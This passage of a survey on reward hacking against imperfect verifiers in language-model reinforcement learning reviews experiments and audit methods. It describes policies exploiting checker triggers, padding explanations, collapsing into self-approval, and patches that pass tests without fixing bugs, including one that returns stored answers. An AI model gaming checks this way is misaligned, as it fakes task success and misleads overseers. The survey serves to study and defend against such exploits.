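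Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But an eventual recovery may come too late for a real run. In the theoretical model, the failure rate eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ under a perfect verifier, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if the verifier rejects some right answers. Gupta and Joshi add that a KL penalty stops the policy short of the clean end point, by an amount that depends on $J$. They also cite a case that contradicts the theory, in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when experimenters flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although $J$ was still positive, at 0.4.

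### When the policy can trigger the error

The derivation treats $\rho^+$ as a property of the verifier. In fact it is an average over the wrong outputs that the policy currently produces, and it stays constant only if the verifier is equally likely to accept all of them. Let $x$ be the share of wrong outputs that are exploits. In the example,

$$\rho^+ = 0.2 + 0.65x, \qquad J = 0.7 - 0.65x$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $\rho^+$ rises to 0.85 and $J$ falls to 0.05. The mean score rises to 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.87, while the success rate stays at 0.4. If the exploit instead scores 0.95, $J$ turns negative once exploits make up more than 93% of the wrong outputs. A verifier that passed its tests with $J=0.7$ can therefore score wrong outputs higher than correct ones on average, without any change to the verifier.

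Random errors also don't favor one wrong answer over another. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that the remaining failures spread evenly over the possible wrong answers. When one kind of wrong answer earns more reward than the others, failures should concentrate on that kind. Gupta and Joshi found no equivalent theory for errors that a policy can exploit, so the evidence on such errors comes from experiments.

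### What decides between a plateau and a collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports the most controlled of these experiments, including the earlier "python" and "Certainly" faults. Each run trained a language model on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker with one kind of deliberate error. Training lasted up to 500 steps, and the model gave four answers to each problem. The table shows the percentage of new problems that two of the models solved on the first attempt.

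| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

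The untrained Qwen model solved 20.6% of problems when sampled as in training and 53.3% when sampled less randomly. Part of any gain from training may therefore come from the policy becoming less random rather than better at arithmetic.

The two word triggers follow the same rule but have opposite effects on the arithmetic. With "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", it inserted the word but also wrote something resembling a program, followed by an invented output. One such output gave −33.0534 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. The reward for "python" reinforced a whole way of answering that produced wrong results.

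To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They compute each output's advantage from the true rewards, then average it over the set $S_t$ of outputs that contain trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t} A_i^*$$

Suppose one of four answers is right. Its true advantage is +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. A phrase that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while one that appears only in two wrong answers has −0.58.

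They then trained 51 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The outcome depended on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how often the untrained policy already used it. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |
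| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | To answer correctly without the phrase |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct solutions |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | To use the phrase in correct solutions |

A phrase correlated with wrong answers causes collapse if it is common, but disappears before it does harm if it is rare. A phrase correlated with right answers spreads along with them. Soon nearly every output contains it and earns the full reward, so learning plateaus.

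Gupta and Joshi summarise the predictor as conditional advantage times initial frequency, but Egashira and colleagues never multiply the two, and the product doesn't rank these outcomes correctly. It is −1.7 for "reason step by", −0.8 for "let me verify", +1.1 for "add the first" and +3.3 for "to the result", yet "let me verify" has the best final reward. The two numbers work better separately, with initial frequency showing whether the policy already does something and conditional advantage showing whether that behaviour usually goes with failure.

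A verifier's error rate before training does not show how much its errors will reduce task success. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided checker wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start, but success ended lower with it, especially for OLMo. The one-sided rule probably trained the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

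The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a false acceptance only 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but there was no full collapse. The Qwen policy began to collapse, then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger at all. This fits the comparison between 0.85 and 0.95 in the hundred-task example. A policy that can solve 85% of sums gets more reward from solving them than from a trigger that works 80% of the time, but less than from one that always works.

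The same trigger can be harmless for another policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so its success rate tracked the clean run's. The "Certainly" trigger hurt that model more than the base model, probably because it could already give correct answers without the word. Whether a verifier is safe therefore depends on the policy it will train.

False rejections have a different effect. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost every right answer and $J$ was close to zero. We would expect no learning from that $J$. Instead, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic after a delay. A policy that avoids false rejections still has to find the correct answer to earn reward, which is unnecessary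 if it can trigger false acceptances.

Occasional use of a trusted checker helps, but it usually doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the faulty one. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker for one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one step in two. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so its steps gave zero advantages and in effect only the exact steps trained the policy. The false positive rate still rose to 1 in these repaired runs, and a developer who went back to the faulty checker alone would have no protection against the exploit.

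The main patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model, but the experiments used arithmetic tasks and errors planted in the verifier. A verifier whose errors were not planted may have many triggers, some of which depend on the task as well as the wording.

### Why some imperfect verifiers are good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short programming problems, each with three unit tests, and corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, with probability $p$, they swapped every pass and fail in a group. They then evaluated the trained policies on 90 other problems using uncorrupted test results.

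With no corruption, the average late score was 0.890. It stayed within one percentage point of that at corruption rates from 5% to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The confidence interval for the 20% rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate loss at that rate.

The mathematics makes this tolerance unsurprising. Inverting a whole group changes each reward $r$ to $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage. A group keeps its advantage $A$ with probability $1-p$ and gets $-A$ with probability $p$, so

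$$E[A'] = (1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

At $p=0.2$, the average update has the right direction and 60% of the size it would have without verifier errors. The factor $1-2p$ is $J$ when both error rates equal $p$.

Even when errors are random, their effect depends on more than their rate. At a corruption rate of 10%, inverting whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, against 0.900 for clean training. Inverting the results of individual outputs gave 0.864, and inverting individual test results gave 0.854. Corrupting single outputs scrambles their ranking within the group, while group-level inversion leaves each group's ranking either intact or fully reversed. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs per setting.

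The two studies agree when their results are compared by type of verifier error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, regardless of what the policy had written. No phrase or habit could make a false acceptance more likely, so the policy could not learn to exploit the errors. Egashira and colleagues also found that training tolerated random errors. The plateaus and collapses they observed came from false acceptances that depended on a property of the output. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled runs did not model persistent blind spots of that kind.

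In a further experiment, Plesner and colleagues did use verifiers with natural blind spots. They replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score on the real tests peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 at step 39 and ended at 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones. Each judge had only one run, and the judge's reward was measured on training problems while the real-test score was measured on different problems. The curves are therefore consistent with exploitation but don't prove it. They do show that the title's claim depends on the verifier.

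Some natural errors follow a pattern but do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems. The share of false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps. A gap between score and success that widens as the policy trains is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than a gap measured at a single point.

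### A fixed verifier and shifting outputs

A verifier's test results describe its errors on the outputs it was tested on. Training changes the model's outputs, and this *distribution shift* can make the results obsolete even when the verifier stays the same.

Part of the shift occurs because exploits become more common during training. Suppose that one output in 500 is an exploit before training. A test on 200 outputs then has a 67% chance of containing none. Even in a much larger test, the exploit would barely change the measured $\rho^+$. In the hundred-task example, an exploit share of 0.2% among wrong outputs raises $\rho^+$ from 0.2 to 0.2013. After training, the same exploit accounts for 60% of all outputs. The early measurement of $\rho^+$ was accurate, but the error that later mattered most was then too rare to have much effect on it.

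Training can also produce outputs that no test contained. As *No Free Checker* points out for robots, a verifier may agree with people on ordinary attempts but fail on those that training moves the policy toward. The survey therefore favours judging a verifier by the policy it trains. Its audit found that some resources for evaluating robot policies, such as WorldGym, lacked a measurement of the verifier's error on the attempts it would score.

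Wrong answers can become harder to detect even without exploitation. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. In the formula, $\rho^+$ was therefore 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one. This comparison is between different models, not stages of training one model. The closest evidence from a training run comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' work with medical rubrics. Under their weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend under a stronger judge.

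The natural response is to keep testing the verifier on fresh outputs, but shifting outputs can mislead that test as well. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied verifiers that check one part of a task. Suppose a mathematics answer succeeds only if it is correct and puts the result in a required box, and one verifier checks only the box. A common test score, the AUC, is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. For the box verifier it is

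$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $q$ is the share of failures that do have the box. $A_{\text{own}}$ compares successes with failures that lack the box, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares them with failures that have it. A perfect box verifier has $A_{\text{own}}=1$ and $A_{\text{cross}}=0.5$, since it can't separate two boxed answers. Its AUC is therefore $1-q/2$, which falls as the policy learns to use the box.

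In the experiment, training raised the success rate from 30% to 65% and $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96. The box verifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to chance, because the policy had stopped omitting the box, which was the mistake the verifier was meant to catch. The verifier still separated successes almost perfectly from failures without a box.

Retraining the verifier in response can be harmful. The fresh outputs contain few examples of the old mistake, so the retrained verifier may stop recognising it. In tests on electrocardiogram data, such retraining made the verifier worse on outputs from other generators and led to more violations of the requirement it was meant to enforce. Keeping examples of the old failures in the retraining data prevented this. A falling test score during training therefore has two possible explanations, and distinguishing them requires testing the verifier on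 the kind of failure it is meant to detect.

### When the policy grades itself

With self-grading, the reward changes together with the policy. He and colleagues worked out where this leads when the reward goes to the policy's own majority answer. Suppose the policy gives the majority answer with probability $m$, and a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ holds it near its current behaviour. If training fully optimised this reward, the new probability $m'$ would satisfy

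$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{m}{1-m}$$

With $\beta=1$, the probability of a majority answer would rise from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real update covers only part of each jump, but in the same direction. He et al. proved that if the majority answer stays the same and each update strengthens it, the policy ends up giving that answer every time. They call this *sharpening*. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so verifier confidence approaches 1 either way.

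Self-grading gives perfect rewards on some tasks and inverted ones on others, and the mean score doesn't distinguish them. In the earlier group of eight answers, five were 12, two were 15 and one was 9. If 12 is right, the majority reward makes no errors and the index $J$ is 1. If 15 is right, the reward rejects both right answers and accepts five of the six wrong ones, so $J$ is 1 − 5/6 − 1 = −0.83. The mean score is 5/8 in both cases.

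To observe sharpening directly, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for certainty. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's preference for its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

In some runs on a large set of problems, almost every reward ended up wrong. If every problem had kept its first majority answer, accuracy would have settled at the share of problems on which that answer was right, so updates on some problems must have changed the answers to others. In one majority-vote run reported by Gupta and Joshi, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the majority reward kept rising. Tuning only postponed the decline, and in He and colleagues' most stable settings, collapse came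 at around 1,000 steps.

The form of the collapse depended on how the reward measured certainty. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all tokens, which favours short outputs, so the answers shrank. Two others averaged uncertainty over the tokens, so the policy padded its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict. Majority voting declined more slowly.

Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to exploitation. He and colleagues suggest that a policy can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour, and they found that the policy moved less from its starting point when trained on the smaller sets. In one test, they chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. Training reinforced those wrong answers, yet accuracy on two separate benchmarks improved. Sharpening can evidently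 help on problems where the policy's initial preference is right, even when that preference is wrong on the training problems.

Self-grading did better when the policy had something definite to check. In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking an expression is much easier than finding one. In a study by He and colleagues, the policy judged its own expressions. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200 and then recovered, and true success kept rising. An instruction-tuned model succeeded with both checking prompts, but a base model succeeded with only one.

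On tasks that are harder to check, a policy that acts as its own verifier can also get a high score by judging its responses too leniently. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions and had the same model judge its responses against a checklist. Without safeguards, the model came to approve nearly every item on every checklist, a failure they call *always-yes collapse*. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400.

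Two proposed causes are that the generator and the verifier share biases and that they share parameters. Because of the shared biases, the verifier is most likely to be overconfident about the responses that the generator produces easily. Because of the shared parameters, an update can raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the verifier more lenient, and the objective does not favour improvement. In the hundred-task example, if the verifier drifted until it gave 0.9 to ordinary failures, the mean score would rise from 0.34 to 0.90 with all 100 outputs unchanged.

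A further run suggests that the shared parameters cause most of the harm. When Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the initial model as the verifier, the policy neither improved nor collapsed, scoring 73.8% after 200 steps. The frozen copy began with the same biases, but training could not make it more lenient. The comparison is imperfect because the unprotected run lasted longer.

Their remedy changes both how the model judges and what it trains on:

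- The model judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- It also trains as a verifier on examples with known labels, and on its own recent responses where the repeated votes mostly agree.
- A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" votes on mixed-vote items in responses that failed the checklist as a whole.

With labelled examples, three votes and a strong penalty, the IFEval score reached 74.8% after 100 steps, and a weaker penalty gave 75.6%. Adding the model's recent responses brought the score to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three brought it to 77.0%. These gains are small compared with those from a separate verifier, a 20-billion-parameter judge, which took the same starting model to 84.2% in 500 steps. The protected runs also stopped at step 100, well before Dash and colleagues measured the full damage in the unprotected run, so they don't show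 whether the remedy prevents the collapse or delays it.

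## Testing a verifier before training on it

Before training, a developer can score outputs of known quality with the verifier and check whether it ranks them correctly. Measuring its accuracy on the policy's ordinary outputs isn't enough, because exploits are usually rare among them. The test has five steps:

1. Write outputs of known quality for a few dozen tasks: for each task, a correct one, a partly correct one, one padded with irrelevant material, an empty one and an off-topic one.
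2. Score all of them with the verifier.
3. Compute how often the verifier puts two outputs for the same task in the wrong order, and whether its scores are too high or too low on average.
4. Run a short pilot, in which the policy answers a sample of tasks in groups, and count the groups whose rewards are all equal.
5. Decide whether to train, repair the verifier or replace it.

Only the pilot requires the policy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of such a test with full training runs.

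### Selection error and the average gap

The *selection error* is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two outputs whose true rewards differ. A tie counts as half an error, since choosing between equal scores amounts to tossing a coin. Here are invented scores for one task:

| Output | True reward | Verifier's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Partly correct | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
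| Correct but padded | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |

Five outputs make ten pairs. The empty and off-topic outputs have the same true reward, so that pair doesn't count, which leaves nine. The verifier orders six of them correctly. It gives equal scores to the correct and padded outputs, and to the partly correct and off-topic ones, and each tie counts as half an error. It also scores the padded output above the partly correct one, which counts as a full error. The selection error is therefore 2/9, or 22%.

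The average gap is the mean of the verifier's score minus the true reward, here +0.18. A verifier is *optimistic* if its average gap is positive and *pessimistic* if it is negative. The sign is harmless by itself, because subtracting 0.2 from every score would make this verifier slightly pessimistic without changing any GRPO advantage. But a positive gap suggests that the verifier overrates some kind of bad output, and here the gaps for each kind point to padding and off-topic text.

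### The pilot

*Starvation* means that training continues but the policy receives almost no signal, because the rewards within nearly every group are all equal. The pilot measures how close a run is to starvation at the start.

Equal rewards within a group can mean that the tasks are too hard, that they are too easy, or that the verifier can't distinguish better outputs from worse ones. Scoring the pilot's outputs with the oracle separates these cases. If the oracle's scores differ within a group and the verifier's don't, the problem is the verifier. If the oracle's scores are equal too, a better verifier won't help, and the developer needs different tasks or larger groups. A short pilot can miss starvation that begins later, once the policy has learned to get the top score every time.

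### An exact oracle for explanations

To compare test results with training results, Arunkumar and colleagues needed a task in which they could compute the true reward of every output. They chose the task of explaining access decisions. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's tool call, such as sending an email, based on ten features of the request, including the user's role and the destination. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to work out every decision. The policy sees a request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences.

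The oracle checks whether the features cited in the explanation determine the decision. It lists every *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take, but stops doing so if any feature is removed from the set. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one such reason. Recall is the largest share of any single reason that the explanation cites. The true reward is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 2 × 0.375 / 1.375 ≈ 0.55.

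They then built seven kinds of faulty verifier, each with one defect:

- The *sufficiency* verifier checks only that the cited features fix the decision.
- The *recall-only* verifier ignores precision.
- The *outcome-only* verifier checks only that the explanation states the right decision.
- The *noisy* verifier randomly flips whether it counts each feature as cited.
- The *outdated* verifier lacks one of the access rules.
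- The *coarse* verifier treats several related features as one.
- The *model judge* uses a language model to identify the cited features.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against each verifier for 150 steps, starting from a true reward of 0.731. The table gives the test results, the number of steps in which all rewards were equal, and the final true reward on 96 new examples. Paired values come from two random seeds.

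| Verifier | Selection error | Average gap | Steps without signal | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 | Starvation |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 | Dilution |
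| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 | Dilution |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 | Dilution |
| Outdated | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 | No harm |
| Model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 | No harm |

### The four outcomes

Citing an extra feature never lowers the sufficiency verifier's score, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with more of them. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The first run ended with a verifier score of 0.940 on new examples, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations also became slightly shorter, so a developer who monitored only their length would have missed the padding. The recall-only verifier had the same effect, with a final score of 0.974 and a true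 reward of 0.692.

The policy already stated the right decision almost every time, so the outcome-only verifier gave nearly every output the maximum score. In 137 of the 150 steps, the policy had nothing to learn from. The true reward ended at 0.714, within measurement error of its starting value.

**Dilution.** Random flips weakened the signal without pointing the policy toward any particular exploit, but with 15% or 30% noise the policy still ended below its starting point. At 15%, each of ten features has a 15% chance of being flipped, so at least one changes in 80% of outputs. This is much more noise than a 15% chance of reversing a verdict. The effect of a flip also depends on what the explanation cites, so these errors are less neutral than the random ones in Rad and colleagues' model. In an earlier run at 15%, with smaller groups, a higher learning rate and no limit on update size,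 the true reward collapsed to 0.083, though that figure comes from only eight examples.

The outdated verifier's scores were far too low, but it still ranked most outputs correctly, and the policy trained on it ended about as good as with the exact reward. One of the coarse verifier's two runs, however, lost 0.065 compared with the exact reward, more than the 0.05 limit Arunkumar and colleagues had set for a harmless result.

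The researchers had expected the policy to exploit the model judge, because the judge gave the untrained policy's explanations an average score of 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. On the test outputs, however, the judge scored slightly below the true reward and had a low selection error, and the training run did no measurable harm. Whether a judge appears to overrate or underrate outputs therefore depends on which outputs the developer includes in the test.

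### How well the test predicts damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the final true reward under the exact verifier, averaging 0.871, minus the final true reward under the faulty one. They fitted it with

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps in which the rewards differed. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.207, and the observed damage was 0.204. Less than a third of that was a fall from the starting point. The remaining 0.140 was improvement that the exact reward would have brought. For the starved run, the formula gives only 0.07, less than half of the observed 0.16.

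The fit describes these runs better than it predicts new ones. For the fit, Arunkumar and colleagues used selection errors measured after the runs had finished and took $u$ from the full 150 steps instead of a pilot. The optimistic constant is based on six runs.

They then rewrote the trainer in different software and tried eight more configurations, with two models of about 4 billion parameters. The sufficiency verifier caused damage in all ten comparisons, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. Policies trained on it cited more features every time. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error, with constants of 0.565 versus 0.175, but the 95% interval for their ratio runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

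The amount of damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original sufficiency runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The original formula predicted 0.311 for the first new run, but the observed damage was 0.084. The number of trained parameters and the numerical precision did not explain the difference. The policy's initial skill had some effect. When the smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, received more preparatory training, damage rose from 0.017, which could be chance, to 0.087. A policy may need some competence before it can use an exploit, but more preparation did not have the same effect on the Qwen model.

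The test gave similar results on 14 real access policies. The outcome-only verifier's selection error was 0.488, and the sufficiency verifier was again optimistic. But these tasks were so easy that even training on the exact reward had no signal in 85 of 150 steps. As a result, none of the verifiers caused damage distinguishable from zero, and all the evidence linking test results to damage comes from small models explaining one artificial family of access rules.

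Results on the real policies also showed that an exact average can hide padding. On five policies that none of the models had seen, the model trained to pad had the highest F1, 0.779, because it cited almost every feature and its near-perfect recall outweighed its low precision. A developer therefore needs to look at the components of the true reward as well as the total.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

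Huang and colleagues found that making a verifier more accurate on ordinary answers can make it easier to exploit. They used a rule checker for mathematics and had a small language model recheck the answers it rejected. This recovered some correct answers the rule checker had missed, and the trained policy's average benchmark score rose from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned the language model to judge answers better and compared it with xVerify-3B, a verifier that returns a verdict without writing out its reasoning.

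| | Original model | Fine-tuned model | xVerify-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted answers that were right | 68% | 73% | 90% |
| Share of right answers accepted | 49% | 62% | 78% |
| Fooled by a misleading opening | 21.7% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Fooled by an empty symbol such as "{" | 23.6% | 29.5% | 0.2% |
| Fooled by gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Reward during training | Close to the oracle's | Left the oracle's near step 450 | Within 0.004 of the oracle's |

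The first two rows cover only answers that the rule checker had rejected. For the next three, Huang and colleagues took 471 problems and replaced the answers with text designed to fool a verifier, using 13 kinds in the full test. For the last row, they had GPT-4o judge 1,000 outputs at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's verdicts had agreed closely with human judgments.

The fine-tuned model was more accurate than the original, but the policy learned to exploit it with single symbols and long gibberish. The best benchmark score in that run was 55.6, barely above the rule checker's 55.0. xVerify-3B, however, was both the most accurate of the three and the hardest to fool. Accuracy and resistance to exploits are therefore different properties and need separate tests.

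Testing with hostile text doesn't perfectly predict which exploits a policy will use, either. The original model was nearly as easy to fool with an empty symbol as the fine-tuned one, but the policy never exploited the original. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find the exploit. Fine-tuning halved the success rate of gibberish, but gibberish still became one of the two main exploits. Even a low success rate is enough if the policy can keep producing the versions that work.

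*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, found the same problem with a nearly perfect verifier. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a simple classifier to predict from a language model's internal activations whether the model's answer to a Countdown puzzle was right. The classifier's AUC was 0.98, and using it to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When they used its score as the reward, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 in 100 steps while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

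For right-or-wrong tasks, selection error is one minus the AUC. The classifier's average AUC within each problem was 0.927, so its selection error was about 7%, no worse than that of the harmless verifiers in the access-rule study. But Yeung and Ramaswamy had measured it on ordinary answers, in which phrases such as "step by step" tended to appear in correct solutions. In a second run, the policy learned to use several such phrases in every answer, so the phrases no longer predicted correctness. A test that included wrong answers in this style might have exposed the weakness. The reward experiments used one 0.5-billion-parameter model and one kind of puzzle. The verifier also wasn't completely fixed, because the classifier read the activations of a copy of the policy that was updated during training.

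Given these results, a low selection error is reassuring only if the test includes bad outputs that share the style, length, format and vocabulary of good ones. A phrase's initial frequency and conditional advantage, which Egashira and colleagues estimated from 9,216 answers by the untrained model, can help developers choose phrases to test from the policy's own outputs. A developer can then take wrong answers, add common phrases associated with failure, and check whether the verifier's score rises.

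### Fuzzing a rule checker

When the verifier is ordinary code, a developer can look for bugs by *fuzzing* it, which means running it on many deliberately awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed checkers of mathematical answers, tool calls and short programs. Ray wrote a faulty and a strict version of each checker and looked for wrong outputs that only the faulty version accepted. The planted faults resembled common programming mistakes, such as taking the first number in a response as the answer or accepting a program because it printed the expected text.

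Adding checks one at a time showed how many wrong acceptances each one removed. The faulty tool-call checker looked only for the required fields and accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced that to 374, checking the argument values to 187, rejecting unexpected fields to 124, and rejecting duplicate fields to 62. Requiring the whole response to be a single valid call removed the remaining 62. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut wrong acceptances from 100 to 28 out of 120, a tighter numerical tolerance removed the other 28, and a check for contradictory answers removed none.

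The strict checkers' perfect results are weak evidence of safety, because Ray designed the checks and the test cases around the same list of bugs. Fuzzing is good at finding mistakes a developer can describe in advance, but passing it is little evidence that a checker is free of mistakes nobody thought of.

Ray also tested Math-Verify, an existing open-source checker. It accepted all ten outputs that mentioned the right value in passing without marking it as the final answer. In Huang and colleagues' test on ordinary outputs, Math-Verify was one of the three checkers that almost never accepted a wrong answer. Whether the ten acceptances count as errors depends on the task, since some developers would accept an unmarked answer. But if the rules require a marked answer, the policy could earn reward by mentioning many possible values.

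A tool that checks JSON structure accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A checker that rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero, so the test needs correct outputs in several formats as well as wrong ones.

In 100 trials each for mathematics and tool calls, a random search through prepared responses always found an exploit of the faulty checker within four attempts. Ray did not train a language model, which would probably need longer because the search chose from responses that Ray had written, many of which were exploits.

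### Attacking code environments

Software tasks are harder to fuzz because each one has its own tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) instead asked a language model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the problem. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. Rajan ran each patch that passed alongside the reference fix and compared their behaviour on other inputs.

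With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference in 22.4% of 49 tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, so a low rate from a weak attacker is little evidence that the tests will hold up when training a strong policy. The 49 tasks came from only two software projects.

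Comparing behaviour removed some false alarms. An earlier version of the study had reported 28.6% for the weaker attacker, but on three of the 14 tasks behind that figure, the only successful "exploits" were the correct fix. The comparison can still overstate the problem, because two good fixes may behave differently on inputs not described in the bug report. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs described in the bug report, the rates fell to 8.2% and 21.8%.

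An attacker shows what the tests allow, which may be much worse than what a policy does. Rajan therefore also examined 873 successful attempts from the data used to train an open coding agent. About 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on an input that the bug report described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be incorrect fixes. One incorrect patch checked for the random numbers used in the test and returned stored answers. No person checked the reviewer's judgements, and two model reviewers agreed only moderately.

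Attackers also miss errors that don't look like shortcuts. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, an attacking agent failed to exploit any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then automatically corrupted correct results for 40 tasks, for example by rescaling numbers, shuffling rows or deleting values. Five graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. One checked the number of rows and the minimum value in each table but accepted a table with every location missing. Similar changes to the policy's own outputs can also test the reward during training.

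### Sampling from the untrained policy

A third kind of audit measures which verifier errors the policy already triggers. Zhang (2026) ran one in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the study of weak unit tests mentioned earlier. Before training, Zhang had a small coding model write 16 programs for each task. Each task had about three original tests and a stricter suite of about 105. The audit score for a task was the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the stricter suite.

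These scores predicted which tasks would reward bad programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The stricter tests also make mistakes. Zhang inspected programs they rejected and found that about half were actually wrong.

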